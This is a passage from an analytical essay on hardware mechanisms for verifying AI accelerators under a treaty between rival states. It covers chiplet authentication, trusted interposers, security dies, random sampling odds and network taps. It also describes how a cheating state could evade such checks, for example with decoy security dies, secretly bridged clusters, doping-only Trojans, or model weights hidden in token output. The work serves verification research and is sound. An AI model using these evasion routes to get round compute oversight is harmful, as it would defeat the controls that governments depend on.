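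They also treat the interposer as a target. A dishonest assembly firm could put a Trojan in an active interposer, which would be especially damaging if the interposer were the root of trust. Some joints between a die and an interposer are too small for acoustic scanning to reveal, so thorough inspection may require taking sample packages apart.

Authenticating chiplets with keys is much easier than inspecting them, but it cannot detect a Trojan in a genuine chiplet. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate chiplets without trusting the assembly firm. It uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties jointly check the chiplets' secret signatures without revealing them to each other. This would prevent a dishonest assembler from collecting signatures and using them to pass off fakes.

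Authentication and a trusted interposer therefore complement each other, because authentication identifies the die in each position and the interposer limits what that die can send or request if it turns out to be malicious.

### Whom each design trusts

| Design | Parties it still trusts | Parties it tries not to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Split manufacturing | The chip's designers, their software suppliers and the plant that adds the upper wiring | The plant that makes the transistors |
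| Interposer as root of trust | The interposer's designer and foundry, the assembly firm, whoever writes the rules, and the system's owner | Designers and foundries of the other chiplets |
| Separate security chiplet | The chiplet's designer and foundry, the makers of the network that supplies its signals, and the assembly firm | Designers and foundries of the other chiplets, as far as the signals cover them |
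| Chiplet authentication | Whoever records the genuine signatures, and the foundry as regards Trojans | Distributors and, in *SAFE-SiP*, the assembly firm |

The interposer design removes the most companies from the list, since a buyer could use chiplets from anywhere. But it concentrates trust in the few that remain. A Trojan in the interposer could read or change everything that passes between the dies, whereas one in a single chiplet could do limited damage.

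Checking the interposer for Trojans would be easier than checking the chiplets. In the 2020 design, the part of the interposer that contains circuits measures about 6 square millimeters and uses an old 90 nm process, and its designers published much of the source code. NDIA's working group estimated that stripping and imaging a 14 nm die of 25 square millimeters would cost about $200,000. A smaller die with larger features should cost less to inspect this way.

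Nabeel and colleagues also trust the people who run the finished system. They assume "a trusted runtime environment" and exclude physical attacks by malicious users. Someone outside the package has to load the programs and the first data through a privileged connection, and the trusted core in the interposer then sets the rules. This suits an agency protecting its own computers, but an owner who wanted to get around the rules could rewrite them.

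## From one buyer to two rival states: what carries over to AI accelerators

The Pentagon owned the equipment it was protecting and wanted its own rules followed, so it could delegate parts of the work to parties it chose to trust. The table lists the trusted parties in the Pentagon's programs and in the New York University interposer design. SRI's dielet represents the SHIELD program, and Intel's MCP1 represents SHIP.

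| Step | Trusted Foundry | SHIELD | SHIP | Quantifiable assurance | Interposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Cleared engineers and their outside suppliers | SRI and its partners | Intel and the converter's designer | The design team and the owners of design blocks | The interposer's designer |
| Fabrication | Cleared staff at the mask maker and foundry | TSMC | Intel and outside foundries | The foundry's managers, who keep the records | The interposer's foundry |
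| Enrollment of keys | Whoever loads the keys | Whoever runs the wafer probe | Whoever prepares the host die | Whoever loads the keys | Whoever sets the memory rules (it has no keys) |
| Packaging | The accredited assembly firm | The fitting facility | Intel and the substrate factory | The assembly firm | The assembly firm |
| Testing | The accredited test company | The chip maker, which sorts out rejects | Intel | The test company | Whoever tests the package |
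| Checking in the field | Everyone in the chain of custody | The server's administrators and the reader's owner | Whoever controls the host's firmware | The analysts who approved the batch | The system's owner |

### If a rival state held each job

Every entry in the table fails if the party listed there works for a rival state and nobody adds a check, but some checks are much easier to add than others.

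In the design and fabrication rows, a state could check a rival's work if the circuit is small and its owner publishes the layout. SHIELD's dielet and the interposer are simple enough for a laboratory to image and compare with a published layout. Intel's FPGA is far more complex, and Intel would be unlikely to publish its layout. Trusted Foundry fails in these rows because plants that handle classified chips have to keep foreign inspectors out. Quantifiable assurance also fails, but less visibly, because falsified records would look normal.

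SHIELD's approach to enrollment fails completely, because a rival who copies the keys changes nothing in the dies that a later inspection could detect. At the packaging stage, a challenge to the security die will expose a packager that swaps it for a fake, but not one that leaves some of its wires unconnected. Testing is easier to fix, since a second laboratory can repeat the tests on the same parts.

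The bottom row fails in every column. Whoever controls the server, the firmware, the rules or the custody records determines what result everyone else receives, and under a treaty the prover has the hardware in its own building. Giving control to the verifier instead would make the prover's data centers depend on a rival, so each state has to be able to check the result for itself.

### Which results still hold

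The physical results apply whether the chips serve one buyer or two rival states. SHIELD's contractors made dies a tenth of a millimeter wide, fitted one into a commercial package and read it by radio. Intel joined dies from different companies, and the joints survived long tests of heat and cold. A security die for an accelerator would be larger than SHIELD's dielets and so easier to handle. It would also be wired, so it would not need to communicate by radio through a metal lid. Heat is still an open question. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and any enclosure around it has to let that heat out.

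SHIELD's authentication method would work between two rival states if designers replaced its shared keys with public-key signatures. Each die would generate a private key that never leaves it and release a matching public key. An inspector would send the die a fresh number, and the die would sign that number together with a running count and the state of its tamper sensors. Both states could check the same reply without being able to forge one, and either could show it to a third country as evidence.

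The two states would still have to agree on which public keys belong to real dies. If someone added an extra key to the list, an ordinary computer holding the matching private key could pose as a security die. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of keys, so that others can compare them. Any key that appears in only one table would need an explanation.

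Public-key arithmetic need not take up much silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Petrie's proposal for security blocks that check signed licenses and use fewer than 40,000 transistors each. That is less than half of what DARPA allowed for a dielet, although a die that signs messages must also generate and protect a private key. Signatures also create a new problem, because many methods include a random number in each signature, and a rigged die could use those numbers to send a hidden message. The prover would therefore want a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

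Firmware needs a similar change. A chip's designer normally signs the updates, and Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could abuse this authority. Petrie and Aarne propose that the die accept an update only after enough of the agreed parties have approved it.

Clearances, secret designs and a server run by one side do not transfer at all. A clearance assures only the government that issued it, and a secret design would prevent the other state from checking the die.

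### A prover that owns the hardware

Petrie and Aarne borrow computer security's distinction between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, while an overt one will break the rules openly. A security die that only reports on an accelerator has to withstand only covert cheating, because a state that openly stops reporting has already shown that something is wrong. If the die can also block the accelerator, it has to withstand open attack too. A state that had decided to leave the treaty could assign thousands of specialists to disabling the dies, and would not mind if inspectors later found the damage.

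SHIELD's fragile dielet was a defense against covert cheating. If a thief broke it, the part lost its identity, but the host chip kept working. That would be acceptable for a die that only reports, provided that inspectors visit often enough to find the broken ones. A die that enforces limits has to take the accelerator with it. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this when sensors detect tampering:

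- Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip. Manufacturers could add them without changing the main die.
- Antifuses, which are tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could leave the circuit unusable. The accelerator's designer would have to build in thousands or millions of them.
- A small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, could destroy critical parts. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

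A false alarm would destroy an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars, so the prover would need confidence in the sensors. The verifier would have doubts about the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably get through the best ones available today, although they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. That cost matters because training a large model in secret might take thousands of altered accelerators, although Petrie and Aarne note that stealing a powerful model might take only one.

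A treaty also asks a harder question than SHIELD did. "Is this the part on the label?" has an answer that somebody recorded in advance. Nobody has a recorded answer to "What did this accelerator do last month?", so the operator has to declare the work and the security die has to check the declaration. Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to do this:

1. The system keeps detailed logs, and people audit them. This is the simplest method, but the auditors learn a great deal about the operator's models.
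2. Software tries to recognize forbidden work from the code and usage patterns.
3. The operator declares each operation and each transfer of data, and the die checks a sample.
4. The accelerator accepts work only through a limited set of approved commands.

Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the most research effort into the third method. For example, an operator might declare that an accelerator has multiplied table A by table B and stored the result as table C. The security die reads a few rows of A and columns of B, repeats that part of the multiplication, and compares the result with C. It does the same for other operations chosen at random. Together, the declarations from all the accelerators describe the whole job, so software can use them to calculate figures such as the number of operations that went into training a model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a language for these declarations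 and a system for checking them would take about 20 person-years to develop.

Even if every die reports correctly on its own accelerator, the combined report could be wrong. An operator could declare two separate clusters and secretly join them with a bridging device, so that a job too large for either cluster looks like two permitted jobs. SHIELD and SHIP provide no experience with this problem because neither had to combine reports from thousands of devices.

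### A genuine die that does nothing

Baker and colleagues warn that even an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, so the verifier has to confirm that it is part of how the rest of the chip works.

A separate security die becomes a decoy if the accelerator's designer routes the real work around it and feeds it harmless data. Its layout and key would still be genuine, so it would pass every test inspectors ran on the die alone.

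How easily a designer could do this depends on the connection. One of Petrie and Aarne's options is a plug-in device that reads the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might falsify these readings, because they pass through several other components. For stronger assurance they prefer what they call an interlock, which puts the security device on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator, so a designer could not withhold data from the device without also withholding it from the accelerator.

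The interlock also reduces what inspectors need to know about the accelerator. They must establish that there is no way in that bypasses the interlock, but they do not have to understand the accelerator's tens of billions of transistors. In a package, they would trace every contact on the main die and confirm that it leads to the security die, to power or ground, or to something else both states have agreed on. This is a large job, but much smaller than checking the whole accelerator, and the designer might be more willing to disclose a map of contacts than a complete layout.

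Power readings could provide a separate check, because an accelerator that draws full power while its security die reports no activity is doing something undeclared. Petrie and Aarne consider the readings difficult to falsify without physical changes, and an early prototype of their system already uses them. The readings are less useful when the declared job and the real one draw similar amounts of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training.

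### Open designs and random inspections

Publishing the design lets each state's engineers look for flaws, but they also have to know that the factory made what was published. Petrie and Aarne would compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. According to Baker and colleagues, images of the chip have to match the claimed layout, and that layout has to match the published circuit. One way to check the layout against the circuit is to rerun the design software, but it may produce a different layout each time, and running it for a modern chip can occupy as many as 100,000 processor cores. A small security die would require much less computing power. Several laboratories could also work on different layers of identical dies at the same time.

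Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs as another way to make inspection easier. An FPGA's repeating structure makes irregularities easier to find. Its user loads the security circuit after manufacture, so the foundry would not know in advance which part of the chip would do which job and would have trouble placing a Trojan. Inspectors would also have to check the loaded configuration.

The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation, which Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also uses. If a share p of the packages contains an alteration and inspectors examine n packages at random, the probability of finding at least one altered package is

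1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 1 percent of packages contain an altered security die or altered wiring, and inspectors check 300 packages. Each package they choose has a 99 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95.1 percent chance of finding at least one altered package. The result is almost the same for a stock of 100,000 packages as for a million.

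All this assumes that the laboratory recognizes an alteration when it sees one under the microscope. The table shows the consequences of missing one.

| Share of packages altered | Chance that the laboratory recognizes an alteration | Packages inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 600 | 95% |
| 1% | 0% | Any number | 0% |
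| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

Recognition is the weakest assumption. Cankaya cites research on Trojans that alter only the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. These Trojans add no circuitry and leave the layout unchanged, and Cankaya describes them as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work suggesting that close examination of selected areas may reveal some unusual analog Trojans. Until laboratories have found doping changes in blind trials, a treaty should not rely on the 95 percent figure for an attacker who can make them. The figure is more reliable for swapped dies and missing wires, which are much larger.

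The cost is substantial but not prohibitive. Destroying 300 accelerators would cost $9 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, an earlier Nvidia accelerator. Stripping and imaging a small modern die from each would add $60 million, based on the NDIA working group's estimate of $200,000 per die. The total is 2.3 percent of the price of 100,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators might tolerate an extra cost of about 5 percent if regulations required it.

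Random inspection works much better against large-scale cheating than against small-scale cheating. If a state has a million accelerators and needs to alter only eight, inspectors would have to take apart about 312,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one, which no treaty would allow. A treaty that must prevent the theft of a single model would need other protection, such as intelligence work or guards in the data center.

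Neither state could safely choose the sample alone. Cankaya and colleagues describe a method for producing random numbers in a different part of a verification system, and it would work here too. Each state picks a number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them to determine which packages to inspect. The fingerprints prevent either state from changing its number after learning the other's. The treaty would also have to treat an inspection as failed if the prover cannot produce a chosen package. Otherwise, the prover could report every altered accelerator as lost.

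An inspection that correctly detects an altered package could still start a dispute. A package in a Chinese data center might contain an American design, Taiwanese silicon and connections made by Intel, in which the US government owns shares. Beijing could blame the suppliers while Washington blamed Beijing. A mismatch would not show what caused it, which Cankaya observes is true of technical faults in general. A record of who had the package at each step would narrow the suspects, and the two states would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

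### Processors that have to agree

Inspection might be unnecessary if each state could rely on a processor of its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a design with two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc of countries to the same specification. The device locks unless every output matches. A false certificate would require both processors to produce the same false output, which two hostile blocs are unlikely to arrange. Other countries could rely on the device as long as the blocs did not conspire.

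But this arrangement lets either bloc stop the other's accelerators. A hidden command could make one processor return a wrong answer, which would lock the device. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that adding processors may increase the risk of sabotage by a single compromised one. They also suggest using three processors and taking a majority vote. One compromised processor could then neither forge a certificate nor stop the accelerator.

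A third processor needs a third maker that both states accept. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel will gain from foreign concern about monitoring features in American chips. It cites the controversy over Nvidia's H20 chip in China as an early example of this concern. But a company that seems neutral enough to sell commercial chips might not seem so when its processor casts the deciding vote under a treaty. If the company secretly sided with one state, that state would control the result.

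Something also has to compare the answers, and Aarne and Petrie note that this mechanism would still need an enclosure both blocs trust. They suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc, and think that doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 to 10 percent of the accelerator's price. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since each would want an enclosure its rival could not open. They would not apply this to the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a way to restrict the rival's computing.

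Voting among the three processors protects against a false report from one of them, but if the designer of the host accelerator feeds all three the same false data, they will agree on the same false report.

### Watching the factory together

Aarne and Petrie would also put the guarantee processor's factory under joint oversight. Their plan includes several measures:

- Production machines might refuse any design other than the approved one unless an international representative authorizes the change.
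- Each major bloc would keep a representative on site, and cameras would record the work.
- Chips would go to randomly chosen test facilities, which the manufacturer would not run.
- Secure packaging would reveal any tampering between one facility and the next.
- Each customer would receive a random assortment of devices, so an attacker could not direct an altered batch to a particular data center.
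- A sample of about one in a thousand finished devices would undergo extensive tests, and laboratories would image at least some of them.

The plan's counterpart to security clearances is background checks that would look for staff with connections to intelligence agencies, presumably including those of the treaty's parties. A history of loyal government service, which would count in an employee's favor at the Pentagon, might be a reason for exclusion under this plan.

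Aarne and Petrie calculate that sampling one device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching an attacker who inserted 1,000 altered devices, and a 95 percent chance if the attacker inserted 3,000. Their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none of the altered devices, but the 63 percent figure is correct for sampling at least one. They expect the combined measures to make production a less attractive target than devices already in use. Ilhan and colleagues also recommend several layers of defense.

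Joint oversight would be easiest for a plant that makes only security dies in an older process. It would be harder at the packaging plant, where the die is joined to the accelerator, because that plant also handles designs that the accelerator's owner and the United States want to protect. SHIELD's plan for a separate fitting facility could help by putting the riskiest step in a single building, where staff could place and connect the security dies while representatives of both states watched. But the accelerator's designer would still have to provide the contacts and disclose where they lead.

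### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya thinks these remedies pursue the wrong goal. The *System Overview*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urges researchers to give low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build shared electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads, and Cankaya writes that they failed with all but very simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that each state rely only on chips it has made itself, and that both inspect only parts with no computing ability, such as optical splitters. The simplest splitters are fused glass fibers, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

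The system works in two stages. During normal operation, devices called network taps copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They calculate cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic and send only the fingerprints to the verifier. The prover receives a copy of everything the taps send, so it can check that they send nothing else. The prover also keeps the original traffic.

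Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data. The data goes into a sealed room in the prover's data center. The room contains three small computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each repeats the declared calculation and checks whether it produces the recorded output. A result leaves the room only if all three agree.

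The repeated calculations need a fast accelerator, which nobody in this scheme trusts. Cankaya proposes pairing it with a much simpler chip that its owner does trust. The simple chip gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so the accelerator cannot fake a match. The simple chip then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed output.

Cost and time favor monitoring accelerators from outside. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to be ready in weeks or months. Baker and colleagues also list the ability to retrofit existing accelerators as a major advantage. Outside devices are easier to fix as well, because a faulty network tap could be unplugged and replaced. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in silicon after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate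 that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A security die sealed in the accelerator's package would have the same disadvantage.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work, so a treaty signed in 2027 might have to rely on other methods into the 2030s.

Cankaya's plan still relies on trusted parties, but for different jobs. Guards and inspectors have to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps and nobody replaces the equipment. Each state also has to trust its own chip supplier. The United States and China both make chips, but a country without its own plants would have to depend on an ally. The prover also has to accept its rival's processors in a room with its model weights, and Cankaya admits that leaking even a few bits from that room could matter.

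### What a die in the package can detect

Taps around a data center do not directly detect calculations whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues say their tap, which covers only the outside connections, is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from getting out. This approach is reasonable for a secretly trained model, because the model is large and has to leave the building before anyone can use it elsewhere.

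It works less well if the result is small or the cheater can hide it in permitted output. AI models choose their words partly at random, and small rounding differences make exact repetition difficult, so a checker has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the cheater could hide 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every accelerator is fully occupied and under the cheater's control. In the *System Overview*, Cankaya reports progress on repeating AI calculations exactly, which would remove most of the room for hiding data, but the program is a proof of concept and not yet optimized for speed.

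Data could also leak through radio signals and power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically hold these leaks below thousands of bits a second but not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a two-kilobyte description of a flaw in a rival's software would take 16 seconds.

A security die in the package could detect some of this work as it happens, because accelerators exchange much more data with their memory than with each other. Petrie and Aarne give approximate figures for the H100 of 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory, 900 between neighboring accelerators and 128 to the wider network. A device on the network connection therefore handles at most about 4 percent as much data as passes between the accelerator and its memory. If an operator loads a second, undeclared model, its weights must pass through the memory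 connection each time the accelerator uses them, even if nothing leaves the building. Monitoring that connection would not detect work that stays entirely inside the main die, but large models do not fit there.

Baker and colleagues agree that mechanisms built into AI chips offer the most direct evidence of what the chips do, while outside devices provide only indirect evidence. They also explain that a memory tap would be hard to add later because the memory and the main die share a package, and the connections between them are among the fastest and most tightly integrated in the industry.

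Cankaya offers a partial substitute, in which the verifier could fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the servers return the right data quickly enough, they have no room for a hidden model. But the test interrupts normal work on a group of servers for tens of minutes, and longer if the verifier also fills their solid-state drives. The test also shows only what was in memory while it ran.

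The volume of traffic is also a problem for the security die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its memory would take computing power equal to about 11 percent of the accelerator's own, compared with 0.5 percent for its network traffic. A small die could not examine every byte, so it would have to sample the traffic.

One option is to put the security circuit in the memory. Memory makers such as Samsung are already trying to add processors to high-bandwidth memory for commercial reasons. A processor there could take snapshots of the accelerator's data and repeat a sample of its calculations. All leading accelerators use this kind of memory, so one design could suit many of them. That would help with the lack of standard chiplets that Olofsson complained about.

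It would also give the task to a company other than the accelerator's designer, much as SHIP put another firm's converter beside Intel's FPGA. Beijing might object that two of the largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are from South Korea, an American ally. But the accelerator's designer could not easily cut off a security circuit in memory that the accelerator needs for every large job.
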